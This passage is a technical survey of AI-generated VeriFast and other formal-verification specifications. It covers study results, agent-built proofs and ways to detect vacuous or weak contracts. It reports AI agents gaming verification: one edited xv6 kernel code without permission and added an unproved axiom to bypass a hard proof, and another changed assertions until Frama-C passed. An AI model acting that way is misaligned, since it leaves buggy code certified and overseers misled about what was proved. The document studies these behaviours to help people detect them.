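The example also shows why the script should return the symbolic heap. The error message points to the read, but the mistake is the `free` one line earlier. The `append_tail` example comes from a 2026 study of VeriFast annotations by Fan and colleagues. They found that VeriFast's messages about heap errors often fail to identify the cause, and they suggest giving the model the symbolic heap as well.

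*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a similar loop for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. After a successful run, the loop removes annotations that the proof does not need, which leaves less for a person to read. VeriFast users could do the same by deleting annotations one at a time and rerunning the tool.

### Which contracts the AI may change

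The simplest policy is to forbid any change to the contracts. A small function shows the difficulty with it. It is adapted from an example by Fan, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of GPT-4o to Generate Verifiable Specifications in VeriFast*:

```c
void increment(struct Counter *counter)
//@ requires Counter(counter, ?v);
//@ ensures Counter(counter, v + 1);
{
    counter->value = counter->value + 1;
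}
```

The addition overflows if the counter holds the largest `int`, so VeriFast rejects the function whatever hints the AI adds. The AI can add `v < INT_MAX` to the precondition, which makes callers responsible for avoiding the overflow. If it isn't allowed to change the contract, it can change the code, for instance by calling `abort()` when the counter has reached `INT_MAX`. The function then satisfies the original contract, but it may stop the whole program. The better choice depends on where the counter runs.

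Fan and colleagues think that freezing both code and contracts is sound but severely limits what an AI can verify, because some programs cannot be proved without a stronger contract or different code.

The distinction between internal and exported contracts removes much of the conflict. VeriFast checks an internal contract against both the function's body and its callers, so the AI can rewrite it freely. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same freedom in Frama-C/WP, another contract-based verifier for C, to try to prove that a program has no run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses or divisions by zero. It assigns an AI agent to each function. The agent guesses the contracts of the functions that its own function calls and starts work immediately. When a guess conflicts with the actual contract, the agents exchange requests until the contracts are compatible.

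Three kinds of conflict can occur, and the stack library could produce all of them:

- **A postcondition is too weak.** A caller pushes 5, pops it and needs to know that the result is 5. The caller's agent asks for a stronger postcondition on `stack_pop`.
- **A precondition is too strong.** The agent for `stack_pop` has required at least two elements, and a caller has only one. The caller's agent asks for a weaker precondition.
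- **The caller's own precondition is too weak.** A function pops two elements but accepts any stack. It must itself require `1 < count`, and its callers must now guarantee that.

Changing one contract often means changing another. If a caller's proof needs a stronger postcondition from a function, the function may need a stronger precondition to prove it, and then all its callers must be checked again. Earlier systems verified the lowest-level functions first and did not let their contracts change afterward, even when a caller's proof needed it.

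Lin and colleagues used VERDICT to rule out nearly all potential run-time errors in a 20,000-line parser for X.509 certificates within hours, a task that had previously taken experts months by hand. But they exclude programs whose recursive data structures need inductive predicates, such as the linked list inside the stack. The third kind of conflict also needs a limit. Callers must prove each new precondition, but an exported function has no verified caller where that proof could fail. An AI that is allowed to change every contract can therefore move all its unsolved problems into the preconditions of the library's public functions.

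The 2026 projects closest to VeriFast's setting keep a person in charge of the trusted statements. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents prove parts of a C compression library memory-safe in VST, the separation-logic verifier inside Rocq. The agents search for proofs on their own, but changes to contracts or to the mathematical models of what the code does go through review. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents then searches for proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents proved security properties of the machine code of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs run to about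 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor semantics that still have to be trusted.

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, applies the same order to everyday software development. A team first agrees on what the software should do and signs off on it. An agent then writes the code and a proof that the Rust verifier Verus checks, and the final review is short.

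A workable rule for VeriFast is to freeze the statements that a person must read and leave the rest to the AI, which can still propose changes to the frozen part. In `increment`, a proposal to add `v < INT_MAX` would show the recipient that the original contract overlooked overflow. Testing can filter such proposals before they reach the recipient. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) has agents write fuzzing programs to try to break a proposed contract. Fan and colleagues warn that test-based checks find only what the tests cover.

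### One attempt per function

Fan and colleagues published the most detailed measurement of AI-written VeriFast annotations in June 2026. Each model received a C function and had one attempt to add everything VeriFast needed.

The 303 functions came from 60 programs, 50 from VeriFast's public repository and ten that Fan and colleagues wrote themselves so that no model could have seen them in training. Of the functions, 134 needed recursive predicates, 45 involved concurrency and 39 contained loops. The other 85 also used the heap in non-trivial ways. Fan and colleagues had a verified version of every function, so they knew a proof existed for each.

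They prepared each function in three forms:

- The **natural-language** form had the C code and a description in English, such as that the returned value is the head of an acyclic list.
- The **functional-behaviour** form replaced the description with formal contracts and the predicates they use.
- The **fullest** form added what VeriFast needs beyond the intended behaviour, such as `malloc_block` assertions and limits on integers.

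Two pilot studies used the 45 functions from the newly written programs. The first compared eight ways of prompting GPT-4o. The best method gave the model one function at a time, with passages from VeriFast's tutorial and sample programs that shared words with the task. The second pilot compared ten models using that method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each verified more than 60% of the functions, while none of the other seven exceeded 49%. Fan and colleagues then ran these three models on all 303 functions in all three forms, which produced 2,727 outputs.

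VeriFast accepted 855 of them, or 31.4%:

| Share that VeriFast accepted | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By input** | | | | |
| Natural language | 36.0% | 26.1% | 11.9% | 24.6% |
| Functional behaviour | 38.9% | 24.1% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| Fullest contracts | 44.2% | 39.3% | 36.3% | 39.9% |
| **By type of function** | | | | |
| Other heap functions | 54.1% | 51.0% | 48.6% | 51.2% |
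| Recursive predicates | 42.0% | 28.9% | 21.9% | 30.9% |
| Concurrency | 21.5% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Loops | 21.4% | 9.4% | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| **All outputs** | 39.7% | 29.8% | 24.5% | 31.4% |

The repository's programs were probably in the models' training data, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. With the fullest contracts, GPT-4o verified 64% of the new functions in the first pilot and 36.3% of the whole set. The new programs were easier, averaging 32 lines of annotation compared with 91 for the repository's.

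The runs were cheap. Gemini's 909 outputs cost $233, which comes to about 65 cents for each function that verified.

#### Changes to the code and the contracts

The models could edit everything in the file, so Fan and colleagues also checked whether each output kept the original meaning. In 246 outputs (9.0%), the behaviour of the C code had changed. Most of these edits caused compiler errors, for instance by including a header file that does not exist. Another 102 slightly changed what the program does, for example by adding or deleting an `if` statement. These are more dangerous because the code can still compile and verify.

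For the contracts, the results depended on the input:

| Input | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Otherwise changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 |
| Functional behaviour | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| Fullest contracts | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| **All outputs** | 2,375 (87%) | 146 (5%) | 116 (4%) | 90 (3%) |

All but two of the weakened contracts came from English descriptions. About one in eight contracts that the models wrote from such descriptions guaranteed less than it should have. The same risk applies to someone who asks for a C library in plain English. When the input included a formal contract, the models almost never weakened it, even though they were free to edit it.

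Fan and colleagues count strengthened contracts as preserving the intended behaviour, which brings their total to 92%. This is reasonable for postconditions, but a stronger precondition weakens the guarantee, because the function then works for fewer callers. They classify each contract as a whole, so their figures don't show how many of the 146 strengthened contracts have stronger preconditions.

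Most of the 90 contracts in the last column were duplicated or missing. A missing contract is also a risk for the recipient, because VeriFast does not check a C function that has no contract.

These percentages refer to all 2,727 outputs, but a recipient sees only those that VeriFast accepts. If all 116 weakened contracts belonged to the 855 accepted functions, 14% of those functions would have a weakened contract. The study does not report the true share, which could be much lower.

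The classification is uncertain. At least two researchers judged each output separately and then settled their differences. They agreed well on the C code, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the contracts the kappa was 0.38, which Fan and colleagues call fair. The researchers disagreed more than 275 times over contracts written from English descriptions, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of the descriptions. A recipient who reads an AI-written contract has to make the same judgement, often alone.

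#### Why the other outputs failed

To find out what went wrong, Fan and colleagues chose 50 functions that the models often failed on and repaired all 354 failing outputs by hand. They counted 1,652 errors:

- **Compile errors (383, or 23%)** stop VeriFast from reading the file. In one output, the contract stood before the function's signature instead of after it.
- **Practical errors (1,167, or 71%)** leave out a step that VeriFast needs, although the logic is right. One function merged two heaps, here in the sense of priority queues. When both were empty, its postcondition followed from the definition of the predicate, but VeriFast could not use the definition until an `open` command unfolded it.
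- **Theoretical errors (102, or 6%)** are logical mistakes. One loop filled an array with ten zeros, but its invariant recorded only that the array had ten elements.

Compile and practical errors make up 94% of the total, and Fan and colleagues attribute them to a lack of knowledge about tools like VeriFast. In more than half of all errors, VeriFast could not find a heap chunk it needed. The most common repair was to add, remove or move a simple command such as `open` or `close`. VeriFast's option for inferring such commands would have fixed 39.4% of the errors with `open` and `close`, without any AI.

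The sample leaves out functions that the models usually got right, so the percentages describe failures on the harder ones. Gemini made 9 of the 102 theoretical errors, compared with 37 for Claude and 56 for GPT-4o. Gemini's higher success rate therefore went with both fewer logical errors and better use of the tool.

#### The 2024 forerunner

Fan, Ni and colleagues tried GPT-4o on 21 of VeriFast's example programs in 2024. They used the same three kinds of input and two prompts, and VeriFast accepted 9 of the 126 outputs. This 7% rate is not comparable with the later 31.4%, because the earlier study counted whole files, and one faulty function makes a whole file fail.

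GPT-4o weakened ten contracts in the earlier study, nine of them by omitting a property such as the balance of an account. It also sometimes removed a bound from a correct precondition. Removing the bound in `increment` would do no harm, because VeriFast would reject the function. Dropping the balance from a postcondition is worse, because VeriFast can accept the weaker postcondition.

Both studies gave the models finished C code. Fan, Ni and colleagues mention a system by Mukherjee and colleagues in which language models write entire C programs for VeriFast to check, but that system does not cover loops or helper functions. An AI that writes its own code can choose an implementation that is easy to verify, an advantage that neither study measured.

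### What agents proved in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had completed much larger proofs about low-level code with other tools. The most relevant for heap code is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how AI agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, completed the proof in Rocq. They used Iris, the separation-logic framework that Jacobs also used for VeriFast's certificates.

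The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions. It runs on several processor cores, and its threads share data protected by locks. The proof has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days, including the time to develop the framework. It covers the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem states a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rule out that case by running the kernel.

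The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model. In one case, the proof got stuck on a function that looks up files. The kernel did not check whether a directory had already been deleted before using it, which could crash the system.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not read the proofs, because Rocq checks them. But they planned the framework in detail and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents are about three times as long as the text of their paper. Some of the specifications had to change. One limited how many disk blocks a file operation may write to the kernel's log, and it first counted every write. The kernel makes more writes than the limit allows, but it stays within the limit if repeated writes to the same block are counted once, since they use only one place in the log. The specification therefore had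 to track which blocks an operation had already written.

Twice an agent tried to get around a difficult proof about `ialloc` by making a change it should not have made. `ialloc` finds a free file record on disk, releases the disk block and then looks the record up again, and the proof had to show that no other thread could interfere between these steps. In one attempt, the agent changed the kernel so that it no longer released the block. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official source repository. In the other, the agent added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, which showed up in an automatic report of all axioms behind the main theorem. A bug in another function, `iput`, had made the original claim unprovable.

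Either shortcut would have produced a proof and left the bug in place. Both have close equivalents in VeriFast, where an agent could edit the C code or add an `assume` command. Comparing the files and listing the assumptions after each run would catch both in the same way.

#### Fuzz tests as specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

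The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a fuzzer's generated data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these tests. Each proof shows that the test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The programs are single-threaded RISC-V binaries with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the proof project took a few weeks.

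The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

A fuzz test and the library it calls form a closed program, and the desired property is nearly the same for all such programs. Using that property as the specification avoids most of the difficulty with contracts, because nobody has to trust Claude's description of what an internal function does. A VeriFast user could do the same by writing a `main` function with the precondition `true` that reads arbitrary input and calls the library.

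The guarantee covers only what the test program does. It doesn't cover a client that calls the same functions in another order or calls functions the test leaves out. VeriFast's contracts are more useful here because they cover every client that meets the preconditions. The fuzz tests also do little to establish whether a library computes the right results, so the project needed another source for that. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

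Some of the proofs apply to code that Claude repaired first, so they cover the code users run only once a library's maintainers adopt the repairs. EconoTimes also notes that Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct.

### What this implies for VeriFast

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a current AI agent in a repair loop with VeriFast. Any estimate of how well it would do has to combine the VeriFast study with the results from Rocq:

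| | VeriFast study | xv6 | OSS-Fuzz libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | Three models from 2024 and 2025 | Agents in Claude Code, 2026 | Claude, 2026 |
| **Procedure** | One attempt, no feedback from the verifier | 102 days of work with two researchers | A few weeks |
| **Source of the specification** | English descriptions or existing contracts | The researchers, with help from the agents | Existing fuzz tests |
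| **Proof checker** | VeriFast | Rocq's kernel | Rocq's kernel |
| **Length of the proofs** | About 2 lines per line of C | About 180 lines per machine instruction | About 33 lines per machine instruction |
| **Result** | 31.4% of outputs accepted | Main theorem proved | 239 tests proved, others not |

The 31.4% is very probably far below what a current agent could achieve. Only 6% of the errors that Fan and colleagues analysed were mistakes of logic, and the loop they recommend gives the model a chance to correct the others. The models in the study also had to rely on a few retrieved passages and what they had learned about VeriFast in training, whereas an agent can read the manual, try a command on a small example and look up how other programs use a lemma.

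The xv6 proof suggests that reasoning about ownership is no longer the main obstacle either. Functions with concurrency were among the hardest in the VeriFast study, where 12.3% of them were accepted. But the xv6 agents had to reason about ownership, shares of ownership and locks across several cores, in a logic closely related to VeriFast's. Their proofs were also much longer than VeriFast would need for the same amount of source code, partly because they covered individual machine instructions.

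Rocq has the advantage of showing an agent exactly what remains to be proved. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* reports that such explicit goals guide repairs better than a solver that times out. VeriFast falls between the two. It usually finishes quickly, and its symbolic heap shows what the function owns at the point of failure, but the agent has to work out which earlier step went wrong.

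None of this gives a success rate, because the Rocq projects report only the proofs that agents completed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also contributed expertise that a typical recipient of AI-written code lacks. Models have probably seen little of VeriFast's annotation language, since VeriFast has far fewer users than mainstream programming tools and its repository contains 770 C programs.

A higher success rate would also not settle whether the results can be trusted. Repeated attempts give an agent more chances to hit a bug in VeriFast, and they may change how often contracts drift. A model with one attempt has no reason to weaken a contract in response to an error, but an agent that has failed twenty times may find that weakening the contract is the only change that works. The two shortcuts in the xv6 project came from an agent stuck in this way.

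Fan and colleagues have published their functions, prompts and scripts, so other researchers could measure the effects of a loop directly by giving a current agent the same 303 functions and access to VeriFast, once with frozen contracts and once without. The most useful figure for a recipient would be the share of accepted functions whose code and contracts kept their original meaning.

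## Accepted proofs that promise too little

VeriFast accepts a function if its body meets its contract, and some contracts are easy to meet. A contract is vacuous if code can satisfy it without being constrained as intended. The examples below are exported contracts of the stack library, because VeriFast checks internal contracts against their callers and mistakes in those contracts do little harm to memory safety.

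### Preconditions that shut callers out

An AI system that sees `stack_pop` reading `s->head` might add that field to the precondition:

```c
int stack_pop(struct stack *s);
//@ requires s->head |-> _ &*& stack(s, ?count);
//@ ensures stack(s, count - 1);
```

No memory can satisfy this precondition, because `stack` already contains the field and `&*&` requires a second, separate copy of it. According to Jacobs's Rust tutorial, the `|->` notation lets VeriFast assume that a field has at most one chunk. So once the body opens `stack`, VeriFast accepts any code that follows, as it did for `stack_reset`, whose precondition was `false`. Unverified clients lose both memory safety and functional correctness.

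Adding `//@ assert false;` at the end of the body reveals the problem. VeriFast should report an error there, and if it doesn't, no execution that meets the precondition reaches that point. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) use the same test for Dafny contracts in *DafnyCert*. They warn that an error doesn't prove the contract is consistent, because a solver can miss a contradiction.

The choice of a variable's type can also make a specification's assumptions contradictory. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from the FaithformBench benchmark in which an AI system had to translate the false claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into Lean. The correct value is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false claim became provable.

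If the contradiction is inside a predicate, it affects every function that uses the predicate:

```c
predicate stack(struct stack *s, int count) =
    s->head |-> ?head &*& malloc_block_stack(s) &*&
    count < 0 &*& nodes(head, count);      // should be 0 <= count
```

No list has a negative length, so no memory satisfies `stack`. Once a function that receives a stack has opened both predicates, VeriFast accepts any code that follows. Usually `stack_create` exposes the error by failing to verify, because it has to build a stack with a count of 0. But an AI system could make `stack_create` call `abort()`, so that it never returns, its postcondition never applies, and the whole library passes. A single test run reveals this, because the program aborts at its first call to `stack_create`. Clients that make this call stop before they can misuse memory, but a client that fills in the struct itself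 runs unchecked code.

A precondition can also be satisfiable and still exclude inputs that users need:

```c
void stack_push(struct stack *s, int value);
//@ requires stack(s, ?count) &*& count == 0;
//@ ensures stack(s, 1);
```

The `assert false` test doesn't detect this problem, but it shows up when VeriFast rejects a client that pushes twice. Because the contract covers only calls on an empty stack, VeriFast would accept a body that sets the new node's `next` field to null instead of linking it to the old list. An unverified client that pushed twice would then lose its first element. Other accepted bodies could corrupt memory when called on a non-empty stack, because VeriFast hasn't checked that case.

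### Postconditions that guarantee little

The weakest postcondition is `true`:

```c
int stack_pop(struct stack *s);
//@ requires stack(s, ?count) &*& 0 < count;
//@ ensures true;
```

VeriFast still checks every memory access in the body, so a use-after-free is an error. The normal body of `stack_pop` fails to verify against this contract because it still holds the stack when it returns, which VeriFast reports as a leak. A body that frees the entire stack and returns 0 passes. Verified callers remain safe because they no longer own the stack after the call, but an unverified client that pops twice would use freed memory.

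The leak check makes `true` conspicuous in VeriFast, so a weak postcondition is more likely to return the memory and leave out the data, as `stack(s, count - 1)` does. Memory safety survives, and only functional correctness is lost. The sign is that `result` does not appear in the postcondition. (With no contract at all, the function goes unchecked and memory safety is lost too.)

Mentioning `result` is not enough if the definition behind it is empty:

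```c
//@ fixpoint bool is_top(struct stack *s, int v) { return true; }

int stack_pop(struct stack *s);
//@ requires stack(s, ?count) &*& 0 < count;
//@ ensures stack(s, count - 1) &*& is_top(s, result) == true;
```

The keyword `fixpoint` introduces a mathematical function. Here, `is_top` returns `true` for every number, so the contract allows `stack_pop` to return anything. Someone who reads only the contract would probably think `stack_pop` returns the top element. The fault is visible in the definition, and also when a client that asserts `is_top(s, 12345) == true` passes verification. Again, the fault affects only functional correctness.

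The predicate `stack` itself can be empty in the same way. The header from the previous section leaves its definition to the AI, which could write this:

```c
//@ predicate stack(struct stack *s, int count) = true;

void stack_push(struct stack *s, int value)
//@ requires stack(s, ?count);
//@ ensures stack(s, count + 1);
{
    //@ open stack(s, count);
    //@ close stack(s, count + 1);
}
```

`stack_push` does nothing, `stack_create` can return null, `stack_pop` can return 0, and `stack_dispose` can open the predicate and do nothing else. All four functions meet the contracts in the header without an `assume` or a `leak`. The library doesn't implement a stack, but it is memory safe for every client, verified or not, because it never touches memory.

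The header allows this because none of its functions lets a client observe the count. Adding the function `is_empty` from Jacobs's tutorial, with its postcondition `result == (count == 0)`, would rule out the empty library because that library's memory holds no record of the count. An implementation that stored only a counter would still pass, so the contracts have to mention the numbers themselves to force the library to keep them.

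### An assumption in place of a proof

In this version of `stack_pop`, the condition `0 < count` has moved from the contract into the body:

```c
int stack_pop(struct stack *s)
//@ requires stack(s, ?count);
//@ ensures stack(s, count - 1);
{
    //@ assume(0 < count);
    // the rest as before
```

Callers no longer have to prove that the stack has elements, which makes the contract look better than the original, but a verified caller can now pop an empty stack. The program then dereferences a null pointer, even though VeriFast has accepted every function in it. An assumption can therefore break memory safety even in a closed program, which none of the weak contracts above can do. A lemma declared without a body has the same effect.

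A text search easily finds the `assume` commands and unproved lemmas that signal an accepted proof may promise too little. Silva and colleagues' checker automatically rejects the Dafny equivalents before it accepts any evidence about a contract.

### Contracts that copy the bug

Suppose the AI's code adds new elements at the wrong end of the list, and the AI then writes a contract to match:

```c
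void stack_push(struct stack *s, int value);
//@ requires stack(s, ?values);
//@ ensures stack(s, append(values, cons(value, nil)));
```

This contract describes a queue instead of the required stack. A stack would need `cons(value, values)`, with the new element in front. The contract determines the resulting list completely, and the code meets it without assumptions. Memory safety is unaffected, and checks for vacuity or weakness find nothing. The only sign of the error is a conflict with the requirement, since a client that pushes 1 and then 2 should get 2 back first but gets 1.

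Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They took 903 C programs with wrong answers from programming contests and gave each to three models together with the English requirement, without mentioning that the code was wrong. The models had to write a contract for Frama-C. A contract that follows the requirement should make verification fail, so every accepted program is a false success:

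| Model | Buggy programs accepted | Contract copied the bug | Contract too weak to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |

With all three models, contracts that copied bugs outnumbered those that were merely weak. This split is approximate, because the classification relies on test runs and agreed only moderately with human judgement (kappa between 0.51 and 0.57). False successes were rare compared with other failures, but each model produced a faithful contract, as judged by Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, for only about a quarter of the programs.

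One of the correct programs, which computes the number of cells in a rhombus as `2*n*(n-1)+1`, suggests why models copy. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it repeated the formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, which builds the rhombus up step by step, it wrote a recursive definition, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula matched. The recursive contract is closer to what the user asked for, whereas the copied one would have verified just as easily if the formula had been wrong. Across all correct programs and models, 22.7% of contracts verified when the models were given only the code, and 18.5% when they were also given the requirement.

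Repeated attempts don't reliably help. Over three rounds of repair on buggy programs, GPT-5.5's share of faithful contracts peaked after the first round and then fell. Wang, Chen and colleagues think further repair may make a contract match the faulty code more closely.

### Accepted, bound and faithful

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate mixes up three properties:

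- **Acceptance:** the verifier reports no errors.
- **Binding:** the proof is tied to the specification, in the sense that a postcondition mentions something the specification defines.
- **Fidelity:** the specification captures what the user asked for.

One test for binding, used in Dafny pipelines that can keep the specification and the implementation in separate files, is purely syntactic. A method passes if at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function that the specification file declares. The test takes less than 10 milliseconds per program component.

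In their example, a method should return the largest number in a list. If the method has no postcondition, Dafny can accept it, but the binding test rejects it, even if the specification file contains a correct but unused predicate `MaxCorrect`. If the postcondition is `MaxCorrect` but that predicate requires only a non-negative result, the method passes both Dafny and the binding test. It could then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and only a fidelity check would expose the error.

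#### Acceptance without binding

For their first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes a Dafny program, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task ten times in three benchmarks of small programming problems. On HumanEval, which has 164 tasks, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 outputs.

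| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those, with a postcondition bound to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of these poor figures. Vempaty and colleagues copied it from the original pipeline, and the model imitated its example, which contains a method without a postcondition, followed by a main method full of `expect` statements. Dafny assumes such statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Dafny still had to prove that the code terminates and that its operations are well defined, but for about 95% of the accepted HumanEval outputs it proved nothing about the result.

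The code itself was mostly good, with 92.6% of the HumanEval outputs passing the benchmark's basic tests. The pass rate was 14 percentage points lower for outputs with a postcondition than for those without. But only 86 outputs had a postcondition, and they may have come from harder tasks, so this doesn't show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

The 1.9% also understates how many contracts were meaningful. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` fixes the result completely but fails the binding test because it names no predicate. The 5.3% figure, which counts outputs with any postcondition, includes such contracts.

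#### Binding without fidelity

The second experiment used Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, in which seven AI agents divide the work of planning, specifying, coding and proving. In an early audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the binding test. Vempaty and colleagues then built the test into the pipeline, so every component that VCG delivers as verified has passed it.

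Some of the verified programs were still wrong. VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs for MBPP-Rust, a set of small Rust tasks, and 124 of them (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed them. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed, only 535 also passed a stricter audit that compared preconditions and ran the postconditions on test cases.

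A test can fail because the specification is weak, because the translation from Dafny to Rust introduced an error, or because the test's expected answer is wrong. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause. All their results also come from one model, so the rates may not hold for others.

#### What carries over to separation logic

The distinction between the three properties applies to VeriFast, but the gap between 99.1% and 1.9% probably doesn't. A C function that uses the heap can't pass VeriFast with a blank contract, because the precondition must give it permission to access the caller's memory, and the leak check makes it account for that memory when it returns.

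For the same reason, the binding test would be nearly useless in VeriFast. The postcondition `stack(s, count - 1)` passes because it uses a predicate from the header, even though it doesn't specify which number is returned. A more useful syntactic test would check whether the postcondition mentions the data passed in or returned. In the count-based contracts, `value` is missing from the postcondition of `stack_push`, and `result` is missing from that of `stack_pop`. The `append_tail` contract that Fan and colleagues verified has the same gap. Like the original, this test would be only a first filter, and `is_top` would pass it.

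Failures of fidelity carry over fully to VeriFast, but only for functional correctness, because memory safety leaves the AI no requirement to misread. VeriFast also reads the C source itself, which avoids the risk that a hand-made model won't match the code. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the consensus code in Etcd, a distributed database, and got essentially the model from the original paper on the algorithm. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

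### How common weak specifications are

Other measurements suggest that incomplete contracts are much more common than completely empty ones. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four AI workflows on 762 Rust tasks and examined 7,081 outputs that Verus had accepted. Of these, 104 (1.5%) had a precondition that was provably false or a postcondition that was provably always true, while 1,672 (23.6%) failed at least one test that compared the contract with known inputs and outputs. In a typical example, a function should have returned the shortest list in a collection, but its postcondition required only the right length, not membership in the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it therefore allowed the answer [9].

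Only 42.3% of the accepted outputs passed both of these checks and a logical comparison with a reference contract. This figure probably understates the quality of the contracts, because more than half of the outputs with a problem failed only the comparison, where Verus may not have found the proof. The researchers also marked 36 of the 61 reference contracts they selected for review as possibly defective.

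*VerusEval* also shows that acceptance rates can mislead someone choosing between tools. With GPT-4o, the workflow AutoVerus got 77.0% of tasks accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's contracts had a postcondition that was always true, versus 0.4% of StarVerus's.

Silva and colleagues use a stricter standard. They call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same valid input, and they prove weakness by finding a second implementation that also verifies but gives a different answer. In one example, the code should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but the postcondition requires only a non-negative number. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original code returns 462, but code that always returns 0 also verifies. The do-nothing stack library is the same kind of evidence that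 the header's contracts are weak.

The collection of 3,910 Dafny methods contains 3,323 weak specifications, but a model wrote many of them to be weak on purpose, so this count doesn't show how often AI systems fail. More tellingly, 252 of the specifications labelled "strong" in one benchmark's single-method files, or 70.2%, turned out to be weak. Human annotators made this mistake too, labelling 19 weak specifications as strong in a second benchmark with 218 methods. Weakness in this sense is not always a fault, since some tasks have several right answers. A strong specification can also be wrong, like the stack contract that describes a queue.

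There is less evidence about separation logic. It comes from the VeriFast study, with its weakened contracts, and *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, which covers two large C++ libraries. In the second study, 5.6% to 17.3% of the contracts that survived testing amounted to `true`, depending on the model and the library. Fuzzing can refute a wrong contract, but it cannot catch these because no input violates `true`. None of the surviving contracts went through a verifier.

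Models also write contracts that are almost right, which are harder to spot. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one task required pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that ruled out only pairs of even numbers, so it accepted 3 and 6. *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models to write Dafny by reinforcement learning, analysed 115 failures and found 60 weak specifications but only four trivial ones.

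Models sometimes take shortcuts that look deliberate. *LiveFMBench* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to help Frama-C prove given assertions about a C program but instead changed the assertions until the verifier passed. Freezing the assertions would have prevented this, but it protects only what a person has written down. In the stack header, the contracts were frozen but the predicate was not, so a library that does nothing could still pass verification.

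## How to audit a specification an AI has proposed

The audit below starts with checks that a script or VeriFast can run and repeat after every correction. It leaves as little as possible for a person to read at the end, because people often accept wrong contracts with confidence.

The example is a C library that implements a stack of integers. Its contracts specify the stored values, so they cover functional correctness as well as memory safety. All numbers in the example are invented. The AI has written 14 functions, six of which the library exports: `stack_create`, `stack_push`, `stack_pop`, `stack_size`, `stack_is_empty` and `stack_dispose`. It has also written these statements for VeriFast:

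| Statements | Total | Left for a person to read |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts of verified functions | 14 | 6, for the exported functions |
| Contracts of unverified functions | 1 | 1 |
| Predicates and mathematical functions | 6 | 3, which the exported contracts use |
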